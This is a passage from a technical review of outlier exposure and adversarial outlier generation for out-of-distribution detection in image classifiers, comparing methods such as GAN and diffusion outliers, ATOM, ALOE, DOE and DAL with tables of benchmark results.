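A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of its predictions at 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually check this only on in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues used test data that were half in-distribution and half OOD, and counted every prediction on an OOD input as wrong because none of the available classes was correct.

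They compared networks with and without exposure after dividing each network's logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. Exposure reduced the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 14.7 to 8.2 on CIFAR-100. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable with a softmax, because even a uniform prediction over ten classes has 10% confidence, which is too high for an input that belongs to none of them. Rescaling the confidence so that a uniform prediction had zero confidence reduced the CIFAR-10 gap further, to 6.7 points.

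These numbers depend heavily on the half-and-half mixture. A classifier that is right on 95% of CIFAR-10 images is right on less than half of the mixed data, so lowering its confidence on OOD inputs is bound to help. The same network could be poorly calibrated where OOD inputs are rare.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In mid-2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) withdrew Tiny Images and urged researchers to delete their copies. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the withdrawal to research by Abeba Birhane. The creators had collected the images automatically using nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of those nouns were derogatory. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said that the dataset was so large, and its images so small, that people would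 struggle to recognise offensive content by eye.

The withdrawal made the original results hard to reproduce. In *A statistical theory of out-of-distribution detection*, Wang and Aitchison (2021) could not replicate them directly and used a shrunken version of ImageNet and SVHN as outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images instead in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images with "divisive metadata" and any from the classes of CIFAR or of the scene datasets Places and LSUN.

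The second part of this cleaning bears on the original claim because Places365 and LSUN were among the test sets in 2018. The full collection must have contained some of the same kinds of scene, although the test images themselves were new to the classifiers. Exposure still works well with the cleaned subset. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reports that it reduced average FPR95 from 55.8% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 47.0% on CIFAR-100.

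Tiny Images had another advantage that a replacement may lack. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of it, so the outliers came from the same source as the in-distribution data and some of the test data. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this explains why Tiny Images worked somewhat better than OpenImages in their experiments. On the six test sets shared by both experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted an average of 5% of OOD images after exposure to Tiny Images and 11% after exposure to OpenImages. Most of the difference came from CIFAR-100, where the figures were 26% and 54%. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks also used different data augmentation. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the two sources worked about equally well.

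### The fixed set in later benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* built outlier sets that share no classes with its test sets. For CIFAR, it took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR's, which left a set called TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, the outliers are the other 800 classes. *AOE* used the same sets in 2026, with outlier exposure as one of its baselines. The table shows the AUROC results from *OpenOOD v1.5* for an ordinary classifier and for one trained with outlier exposure.

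| In-distribution data | Near OOD, ordinary | Near OOD, exposed | Far OOD, ordinary | Far OOD, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The gains on CIFAR are large, and no other method in the main comparison did better on near OOD data for CIFAR-10. However, one of the two near OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, which comes from the same parent collection as the outliers. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improved detection of near OOD data only a little and made detection of far OOD data slightly worse.

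Full-size ImageNet-1K has been harder still. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues report in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that the inventors of outlier exposure could not get it to work there. *OpenOOD v1.5* left outlier training out of its ImageNet-1K tests, partly because no such method had yet succeeded and partly because suitable outliers were hard to find.

By 2026 the method did work on ImageNet-1K, but it was no longer competitive. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Standard outlier exposure, using outliers from a larger version of ImageNet, reduced this share from 75.2% to 61.9%. Mahalanobis++, which scores the internal features of a trained classifier and needs no outliers, reached 49.5%.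 On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the outlier source, outlier exposure still did better, accepting 13.8% of OOD images compared with 19.6% for Mahalanobis++.

Shen and colleagues' method did best in both tests, at 36.3% on ImageNet-1K and 4.4% on CIFAR-10. It also trains on a fixed set of real outliers, but it drops the uniform target. Instead, it learns one set of directions that describes the network's features for in-distribution images and another for outliers, and it scores an input by which set better reconstructs the input's features. However, its AUROC was lower than that of standard exposure (80.8% versus 85.8%) with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as outliers.

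Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested the method on a practical problem, sorting photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The outliers were only 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, selected because ImageNet classifiers mislabel them with high confidence. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 48% to 87% on cars, from 78% to 93% on textures and from 42% to 83% on flowers, with no loss of accuracy. But the classifier still accepted 85% of the flowers at the threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves.

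Shah then used the same 1,600 outliers with a different loss, which acts on the overall size of the logits and leaves the class probabilities on outliers unconstrained. This reduced the share of flowers accepted to 21%, while balanced accuracy on the leaves fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. As in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, the large improvement came from changing what the network learned from its outliers while keeping the outliers the same.

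## The case for outliers produced by a generator

A fixed set of outliers covers only the kinds of input that someone collected. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even a carefully chosen set may miss the fine distinctions that matter when OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes. The alternative is to train a second network, the generator, to produce outliers where the classifier is wrongly confident, including in regions that no dataset covers.

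Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) argued for generated outliers in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, a year before outlier exposure was named. Hendrycks and colleagues took the uniform target from them. Lee, Lee and colleagues first tried real outliers, with mixed results. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers detected almost all outliers. But a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers learned to detect house numbers and became slightly worse at detecting other photographs.

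Nobody can sample every kind of outlier, so Lee and colleagues proposed sampling close to the in-distribution data. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over a large square stayed overconfident near its data. When the 100 outliers were instead scattered over a smaller square around the data, its confidence was low throughout the rest of the large square. They inferred that uncertainty learned at the edge of the data can spread outwards.

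### A generator that cooperates with the classifier

Their method trains three networks together: the classifier f, a generator G that turns random noise into images, and a discriminator D that outputs the probability that an image is real. The objective is

min_G max_D min_f { E_in[−log f_y(x)] + β E_G[KL(U ‖ f(x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))] }

The first term is the in-distribution fit. The second is the outlier loss without its constant log K, with β in place of λ and outliers drawn from the generator. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss. D raises this loss by distinguishing real images from generated ones, and G lowers it by making its images look real.

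The classifier and the generator both minimise the second term. The classifier lowers its confidence on the generated images, and the generator moves its images to where confidence is already low. Lee and colleagues intended this. They treat low confidence as a sign of low data density, so the term pushes the generator away from the data while the discriminator pulls it back, and the images should settle at the edge of the data. Only the generator and the discriminator have opposing objectives. If the classifier is wrongly confident in one region and properly uncertain in another, the second term steers the generator to the uncertain region, where there is nothing to correct.

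A simple case shows how the two forces balance. Fix the classifier, let the discriminator be ideal, and suppose that the classifier's predictions are uniform somewhere off the data. Let k be the average KL divergence on the data. A generator that copies the data with a fraction α of its samples and puts the rest in the uniform region has a total loss of

βkα + α log α − (1 + α) log(1 + α)

This is lowest at α = 1/(exp(βk) − 1), or at α = 1 if that value exceeds 1. With β = 1 and a ten-class classifier that puts 91% probability on one class and 1% on each of the others, k is 1.85 and 19% of the generator's samples copy the data. If the classifier is 99.1% confident, the share is 2%.

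This formula does not include distance from the data. An ideal discriminator rejects every sample outside the data with certainty, so the generator's loss is no higher for a distant sample than for a close one. Training therefore moves samples towards the edge of the data only if the discriminator is imperfect and misclassifies close samples as real more often than distant ones.

The table shows the percentage of OOD images that Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier detected while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

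| OOD test set | Ordinary training | House numbers as outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 13.7 | 99.8 | 25.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

For a house-number classifier, the generator raised detection of LSUN images from 46.3% to 98.9%, although real CIFAR-10 outliers raised it to 100%. Neither reduced the classifier's accuracy.

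The CIFAR-10 gains start from a very weak baseline. The ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 40.7% on LSUN, which is worse than guessing, and training with the generator raised it to 75.1%. Lee and colleagues also tuned β and other settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD data the detector will be used on.

### Generators that oppose the classifier

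Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the sign of the generator's objective in Lee and colleagues' method. Their generator maximises both the outlier loss and the GAN loss, so it searches for images on which the classifier is confident but which the discriminator can still recognise as fake. The generator therefore opposes the classifier and cooperates with the discriminator. This makes it the outlier adversary of the minimax problem, with the discriminator's term as a soft penalty for copying the data. The generator maximises the reverse divergence, KL(f(x) ‖ U), which gives it stronger gradients, while the classifier minimises the original divergence, so their payoffs are not exact opposites.

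How well the penalty works depends on β. Against an ideal discriminator, a generator that moves all of its samples onto the data loses log 4, or 1.39. The reverse divergence cannot exceed log K for K classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Sricharan and Srivastava used β = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so the generator could gain at most 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23 by copying the data, less than it would lose. On handwritten characters they used β = 1 with 47 classes. The gain can then reach 3.85, so an ideal generator would start copying the data once the classifier was uncertain everywhere else.

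They nevertheless report good results on both. Their character classifier detected pictures of clothing as OOD almost as well as a classifier trained on clothing outliers. Lee and colleagues' generator produced whole characters, while theirs produced well-formed fragments. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was on average about 12% higher than with Lee and colleagues' method. The two methods differ in little besides the generator's training objective, so this is the most direct evidence that an opposing generator is better, though it comes from a short workshop paper with two experiments.

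Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, apply the idea to Bayesian networks and ensembles, and to regression as well as classification. They want predictions to return to the label prior, the distribution of labels before the model has seen the input, wherever training data are scarce. Their generator takes a batch of training data as its input. For each point, it averages the encodings of several neighbours and decodes the average into a distribution over new inputs. Its loss has three parts:

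- the entropy of the model's predictions on the new inputs, which is low where the model may be overconfident
- minus the entropy of the generated distribution, which keeps the samples varied
- the squared distance to nearby training points, which keeps the samples in or near the gaps in the data.

The model then minimises the divergence between its predictions on these inputs and the label prior, weighted by 1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance to the nearest training point and ℓ is a chosen length. The weight is 0 on the data, 0.39 at a distance of ℓ and 0.86 at 2ℓ. A generator that copies the data therefore has no effect on the model. An unrestricted adversary could limit confidence on the data to 0.70.

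Willette and colleagues tested four kinds of model on eight regression datasets, with whole clusters of data held out for testing. Their method gave a better likelihood in 21 of the 32 comparisons and better calibration in 22. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.38 to 0.05 for a network with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off. But for SWAG, which samples weights from a Gaussian fitted during training, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.17. These tests measure calibration under covariate shift, not whether the models can detect unfamiliar classes.

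The ablation by Willette and colleagues is some evidence against the minimax argument. Removing the first part of the generator's loss, the search for overconfidence, made little difference on most of the regression datasets, and they call it optional. Much of the benefit seems to come from placing uncertain points in the gaps, whether or not the model was overconfident there.

### The classifier as its own generator

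Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, generate outliers from the classifier itself, without a second network. They define an energy from the classifier's logits, E(x) = Σ_k z_k(1 − exp z_k), and sample inputs where it is low, which happens when logits are large and positive. Sampling starts from random noise, and each step moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the energy, adds a little fresh noise and clips the result to the valid range. Sampling stops when the classifier's confidence settles, usually within 100 steps. Fine-tuning then raises the entropy of the classifier's predictions on these samples, and the updated classifier generates the next batch.

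Zhao and colleagues derive this energy as a substitute for low entropy, but the derivation assumes that log Σ exp z_k is at least Σ z_k. This is false for ten logits of 1, where the left side is 3.3 and the right side is 10. The energy is better seen as a heuristic. It does find inputs that the classifier is confident about, since confidence on the samples was close to 100% at the start of fine-tuning.

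For a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the method raised average AUROC over eight OOD test sets from 91.2% to 95.0%. On CIFAR-100, average AUROC rose from 82.6% to 89.3%. Zhao and colleagues also re-ran Lee and colleagues' method with four architectures on CIFAR-10. It scored below the ordinary classifier on two, including ResNet18 (90.1%), and above it on the other two.

Their other experiments support the idea that the adversary has to keep adapting to the classifier. Detection improved less when they sampled from a frozen copy of the classifier, and it was generally worse when the samples came from a different architecture. The weak points are therefore partly specific to one network at one stage of training, which is a reason to search for them rather than rely on a fixed dataset. But the method has no discriminator to keep samples away from the training distribution, and Zhao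 and colleagues assume that most samples are OOD. They used one generated sample for every ten training images. Detection got worse when they used a larger proportion, which they attribute to some generated samples being in-distribution.

### Coverage and collapse

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) question whether a GAN can find the edge of the data. Lee and colleagues had shown a generator tracing the edge of two clusters in a plane, but their classifier had already been trained on outliers scattered around those clusters, so the generator only had to find where the classifier was uncertain. Vernekar and colleagues trained both networks from scratch. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay near the data but covered only part of the edge, and they varied too little to improve detection. They argue that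 if this happens in two dimensions, covering the edge will be harder with images.

Covering the whole edge of the data with outliers might not be enough either. When Vernekar and colleagues did this by hand, the classifier was still highly confident at many points farther out. Spreading outliers evenly over the whole square fixed this. The result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' inference that uncertainty spreads outwards, although Lee and colleagues' outliers had filled a square around the data instead of following its edge. Vernekar and colleagues relate the failure to Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks, but acknowledge that it does not apply directly to images. The criticism applies less to Sricharan and Srivastava's generator and Zhao and colleagues' sampler, since neither has to stay near the edge.

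Vernekar and colleagues recommend an extra "reject" class for outliers, which classified the distant points correctly in their toy problem. Lee and colleagues had already tried this on images, with worse results. With house numbers as the training outliers, their CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class detected 99.6% of house numbers but none of the Tiny ImageNet or LSUN images, while the uniform target detected about 10% of those images. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that a reject class needs outliers that closely follow the edge of the training data, which the house numbers did not.

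The lack of variety is a common weakness of GANs called mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing the same few kinds of sample. One remedy is to penalise similarity between generated images. Lee and colleagues tried penalising the squared cosine similarity of each pair, which raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of LSUN from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered its detection of house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%. They left the penalty optional. The second part of Willette and colleagues' generator loss serves the same purpose.

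### Generated against real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues compared Lee and colleagues' generator with real outliers on the same architecture. FPR95 again counts in-distribution images wrongly flagged.

| In-distribution data | Measure | Ordinary | With GAN outliers | Then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
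| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The GAN outliers helped a little, since AUROC rose slightly even where FPR95 got worse, but real outliers helped far more. The last column shows the GAN-trained network after fine-tuning on real outliers. The GAN stage probably contributed little to that result, because exposure without a GAN reached an FPR95 of 9.5% on CIFAR-10 in the main experiments.

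Defenders of generators can object that Hendrycks and colleagues tested only cooperative generators, not adversarial ones. The real outliers also came from Tiny Images, the parent collection of both CIFAR datasets. And the GANs of 2018 were poor. Hendrycks and colleagues left out Tiny ImageNet, Places365 and text because GANs could not generate them reliably. A weaker objection is that they used the default settings, while Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs for each OOD dataset. Such tuning is impossible when the OOD data are unknown, so the default settings are the fairer test.

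### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps, can now produce photorealistic outliers. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such method, Dream-OOD. It trains an image encoder so that each image's embedding, a vector of features, lies close to the text embedding of its class name. It then picks training images whose embeddings are far from their neighbours and adds random noise to those embeddings. It keeps the most isolated results and passes them to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion in place of a class name.

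With 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, GAN outliers raised average FPR95 from 48.1% to 85.4% and cut accuracy from 87.6% to 79.5%. Dream-OOD lowered FPR95 to 38.8% and left accuracy almost unchanged. This was only slightly better than the best method that needs no outliers, which reached 41.2%.

Generated outliers now give results close to those of real ones. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, outliers from a diffusion model gave a lower FPR95 than real outliers (40.3% against 54.3%) but also a slightly lower AUROC (90.2% against 91.3%). *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then reduced the FPR95 to 10.7%, with an AUROC of 97.4%. *BOOD* takes the features closest to the boundary between two classes, pushes them across it and decodes the result into images. This success is surprising because an image just across such a boundary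 could belong to the neighbouring class.

These methods weaken the original argument in one respect. Dream-OOD uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned images, although Du and colleagues describe the method as needing only the in-distribution data and class names. Dream-OOD therefore brings in far more outside data than Tiny Images did, and the classifier's gains may depend on that data as much as on the search.

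The newer generators aren't necessarily adversarial either. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that small changes to Dream-OOD's embeddings can have unpredictable effects on the image, and that they mostly vary its content and neglect changes of style or domain. *GOOD* instead uses gradients from the classifier to steer the denoising steps towards images with small logits or unusual features, which a detector would already score as likely outliers. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the generator moves towards outliers that the classifier handles well, and something else has to keep them close to the data. *GOOD* does this with a prompt naming a known class and a mixture of 25 step-size settings, so that some images end up near the data and others farther away.

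Choosing which outliers to generate is still difficult. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that a key challenge is sampling outliers that are varied, representative and distinct from the in-distribution data.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, take a more direct approach for systems that locate objects in road images. They used ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street, used Stable Diffusion to add them to real scenes, and trained the detector to label them as one extra class. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On three benchmarks of road hazards, their detector scored 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the best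 earlier method.

The generator sometimes painted another car when the request was for a penguin. Ilyas and colleagues used a second model to check each result and restored the original image when the wrong object appeared, which left them with 11% fewer outliers than attempts. They found that accurate labels for the painted objects mattered more than how many objects there were or what they were.

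## The case for worst-case search around real outliers

Worst-case search is a compromise between fixed and generated outliers. It starts from real outliers and trains the model on the hardest inputs near them, which should also lower its confidence on outliers outside the sample.

Wang, Fang and colleagues explain the reason mathematically. If moving an input by a distance d changes the outlier loss by at most L·d, then after ordinary outlier exposure the loss on future OOD data can exceed the loss on the training outliers by at most L·W. Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. The guarantee weakens as future data lie farther from the training outliers. If the model also keeps the loss low everywhere within a distance ρ of those outliers, only the remaining distance, W − ρ,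 should add to the bound.

Researchers have tried adversaries of increasing power, from one that can only choose among the real outliers to one that can move some of them a long way. Except where noted, FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

### Choosing from a pool

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATOM* that most images in a large collection are too easy for the network to learn anything from. Their classifier has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of that class is the OOD score. Before each epoch, they draw 400,000 images at random from Tiny Images, score them with the current network and sort them from lowest to highest. They skip the first fraction q of the list and train on the next 100,000 images.

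With q = 0, this rule picks the quarter of the pool with the highest loss. This choice exactly solves the inner maximisation when the adversary can give each image at most four times its original weight. The table shows how FPR95 on six OOD test sets changed with q.

| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 44.4 |
| 0.125 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
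| 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 |

The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers but not for the CIFAR datasets, because Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images and these have the lowest OOD scores. Training on them as outliers teaches the network to reject in-distribution images, which is the problem that an unrestricted adversary creates. With outliers from a small-image version of ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest outliers (q = 0) worked best for all three datasets.

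The right q is hard to find in advance. Chen and colleagues used held-out outliers from Tiny Images to choose it and picked 0.5 for CIFAR-100, although 0.125 would have done better on the test sets.

They also prove that mining can help in a simplified setting. The in-distribution data follow a d-dimensional Gaussian, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball whose centre it has to learn. Most outliers in the pool are so far away that any reasonable ball excludes them, and a few are actually in-distribution data. Only the small share just outside the data can be used to detect that the centre is slightly off. A detector that roughly estimates the centre, then keeps only outliers at a moderate distance from it, needs fewer in-distribution examples. In one case the number falls from about d^(3/4) to about d^(1/2), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a drop from 1,000 to 100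 when d = 10,000. However, the number of outliers the proof requires in that case grows exponentially with √d, unless the useful outliers surround the data evenly.

In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) object that such a rule is greedy because it relies entirely on the network's current estimate of the boundary between in-distribution data and outliers, which may be wrong. They add a Bayesian linear layer with weights w, which computes w·φ(x) from the network's features φ(x). Its target is 3 for outliers and −3 for in-distribution data, so zero marks the boundary. An outlier's boundary score is −|w·φ(x)|, which is highest at the boundary.

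Because the layer is linear and has a Gaussian prior, its weight posterior is also Gaussian and has an exact formula. Before each epoch, the method draws one w from this posterior, uses it to score 400,000 outliers and trains on the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores. It then updates the posterior with features from the last four epochs. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose between options of uncertain value. Where the data leave the boundary uncertain, different draws of w put it in different places, so training covers several plausible boundaries rather than just one.

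This is not strictly a worst-case rule. When the layer confidently mistakes an outlier for in-distribution data, the outlier has a value near −3 and therefore a low boundary score, so the method skips it despite its high loss. Like a positive q in ATOM, this helps keep near-duplicates of in-distribution data out of training.

Ming and colleagues used outliers from a small-image version of ImageNet and a loss that acts on the overall size of the logits. With this loss, replacing random selection with Thompson sampling reduced FPR95 from 4.6% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.3% to 15.1% on CIFAR-100. Tripling the number of random outliers reduced it only to 19.2% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues' greedy rule reached 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 20.0% on CIFAR-100, where it was no better than the 19.5% from ordinary exposure.

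The choice of outlier pool had a much larger effect than the selection rule. Chen and colleagues used the same type of network and the same six test sets but drew outliers from Tiny Images. In their experiments, ordinary exposure had an FPR95 of 49.2% on CIFAR-100.

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested an adversary that can only reweight the outlier pool, within a χ² divergence limit. On CIFAR-100, training against it gave an FPR95 of 46.9%, slightly worse than the 45.7% from ordinary outlier exposure, but AUROC rose from 87.6% to 89.2%.

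### Moving each outlier a short distance

A stronger adversary can alter the images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, propose a method called ALOE, which minimises

E_in[max_δ −log f_y(x + δ)] + λ E_out[max_δ H(U; f(x + δ))]

where δ is a change to the image that alters no pixel value by more than ε. In the main experiments ε is 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The adversary perturbs both kinds of input, making the correct class less likely on in-distribution images and the predictions less uniform on outliers. It searches by taking small steps that raise the loss and clipping the result back to the permitted range.

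ALOE was a response to attacks on detectors. The table compares FPR95 on clean test images with FPR95 after an attacker changes each pixel by at most 1/255. The attacker lowers the model's confidence on in-distribution images and raises it on OOD images. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| In-distribution data | Exposure, clean | Exposure, attacked | ALOE, clean | ALOE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
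| GTSRB | 0.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 5.5 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |

Ordinary exposure therefore offers almost no protection against an attacker on CIFAR, even when the attacker's changes are too small to see. ALOE helps, but it slightly worsened detection on clean images for both CIFAR datasets. Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing only the in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10 this gave an FPR95 of 88.9% under attack, so most of the protection came from perturbing the outliers.

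ATOM mines outliers, then perturbs half of each batch it selects. In its tests, the attacker altered only the OOD images. The corruption test applied 15 types of common corruption to each OOD image at five strengths and kept whichever of the 75 versions best fooled the detector. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for mining and perturbation separately.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
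|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exposure | 3.7 | 99.9 | 56.3 |
| Mining only | 1.9 | 99.9 | 30.6 |
| Perturbation only | 2.7 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| Both (ATOM) | 1.7 | 20.6 | 25.3 |

Mining alone gave no protection against the attacker, and perturbation was much more effective when the outliers were already hard. None of these methods trained on corrupted images, so the corruption results are the best evidence here that protection extends beyond the permitted set. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where ATOM still accepted 93.2% of the corrupted OOD images.

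Searching a small ball around each outlier helps less with clean images of unfamiliar things, because an imperceptible change cannot turn a photograph of a kitchen into one of a house number. Adding perturbation to mining reduced FPR95 from 36.9% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' experiments, perturbing the outliers' pixels gave an FPR95 of 45.2%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary exposure.

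Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025), use larger perturbations and a search that needs less computation. They take a single step in the direction that lowers the classifier's energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is low when some logit is large and positive. The step makes the outlier look more like in-distribution data to a detector that scores inputs by their energy. Their starting outliers are about 10,000 GAN-generated images instead of real photographs, so the experiment tests the adversary without testing whether real starting points help.

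The most useful part of the experiment is a control that replaces the adversarial step with random noise. The table shows FPR95 with energy as the anomaly score. Botschen and colleagues don't specify which inputs count as positives, so the figures can be compared only with each other.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 28.9 | 42.4 |
| With random noise | 16.3 | 31.2 |
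| With adversarial step | 16.0 | 24.7 |

On CIFAR-10, random noise produced almost all of the gain, and on CIFAR-100 it produced almost two-thirds. Part of this may be an artefact, since two of the eight OOD test sets consist of pure noise. A stronger, multi-step adversary did consistently worse than the one-step version, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from finding the worst case.

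### Perturbing the network

DOE, the method of Wang, Ye and colleagues, leaves the outliers alone and perturbs the network's weights. Suppose that the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Replacing W with W(I + αA), where I is the identity matrix, A is another matrix and α is a small number, gives

W(I + αA)x = Wx′, with x′ = (I + αA)x

The perturbed network gives the same output for x as the original network gives for x′. Training the perturbed network to be uncertain about x is therefore similar to training the original on a new outlier x′, without creating the image. The same reasoning applies to later layers, with internal features in place of pixels. The proof assumes that every weight matrix has an inverse, so that changes in all the layers can be translated back into changes to the image. Standard networks do not satisfy this assumption because their layers differ in width.

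The adversary chooses the perturbation that maximises what Wang, Ye and colleagues call regret, which is the network's outlier loss minus the lowest loss that any network could achieve on the same outliers. The subtraction is meant to stop the adversary from concentrating on outliers that no network could handle. If regret is computed exactly, the subtraction has no effect, because a network whose weights are all zero gives uniform predictions everywhere, so the lowest possible loss is log K for any set of outliers. Any practical difference must come from how the method estimates regret, which is based on how steeply the outlier loss changes when all the logits are scaled by a common factor.

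The search takes one gradient step per batch and averages the perturbation over successive batches. It has no mechanism to keep the implied outliers away from the in-distribution data, and Wang, Ye and colleagues assume that these outliers are valid.

With Tiny ImageNet as the outlier source, DOE reduced average FPR95 from 12.4% to 5.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.7% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, with outliers from a larger version of ImageNet, it reduced FPR95 from 73.8% to 59.8%. But random perturbations of the weights lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to between 32.5% and 32.8%, which is about two-thirds of DOE's improvement. This matches Botschen and colleagues' result for CIFAR-100 and resembles Willette and colleagues' finding that the search for overconfidence was optional in their generator. Much of the benefit of these adversaries seems to come from making the outliers more varied,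 and a smaller part from making them as hard as possible.

### A Wasserstein ball around the outliers

Distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), by Wang, Fang and colleagues, lets the adversary choose any distribution Q within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training outliers. This limits only the average distance the outliers move. With 1,000 outliers and ρ = 1, the adversary can move each by 1, or move ten by 100 and leave the rest in place. ALOE's adversary cannot make such trades because each image has its own limit.

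Searching over all these distributions directly is impossible, since there are infinitely many and each can spread over the whole input space. A known theorem on optimal transport replaces the search with an easier one. Write ℓ(x) for the outlier loss, c(x′, x) for the distance from x to x′, and x_1, …, x_m for the training outliers. Then

max_Q E_Q[ℓ(x)] = min_{γ ≥ 0} { γρ + (1/m) Σ_i max_{x′} [ℓ(x′) − γ c(x′, x_i)] }

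where Q ranges over the ball. The number γ acts as a price per unit of distance. Given a price, the adversary moves each outlier to the point x′ where the loss minus the cost of travel is highest, and it can do this for each outlier separately. Minimising over γ then finds the price at which the average distance travelled matches the budget.

The right side can't be smaller than the left. Take any Q in the ball and any penalty γ per unit of distance. Q's average travel distance is at most ρ, so the average penalty is at most γρ. The expected loss under Q is therefore at most γρ plus the average of the loss minus the penalty, and choosing the x′ that maximizes this difference for each outlier can't lower that average. The lowest of these upper bounds equals the left side, by the theorem.

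Suppose there are two outliers with zero loss. Moving outlier A raises its loss by 2 per unit of distance for up to three units, while moving outlier B raises its loss by 1 per unit. If ρ = 1, the adversary can move the outliers a total of two units, and its best plan is to move A the full two units. This raises A's loss to 4 and the average loss to 2. On the right side of the formula, no move gives a net gain when γ = 2, so the sum is zero and the total is γρ = 2. Setting γ = 1.5 gives 1.5 + (3 × 0.5)/2 = 2.25, and γ = 3 gives 3. The minimum is 2, which matches the average loss under the adversary's best plan.

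DAL runs this search on the network's internal features instead of on pixels, which is cheaper. For each batch of 256 outliers, the algorithm

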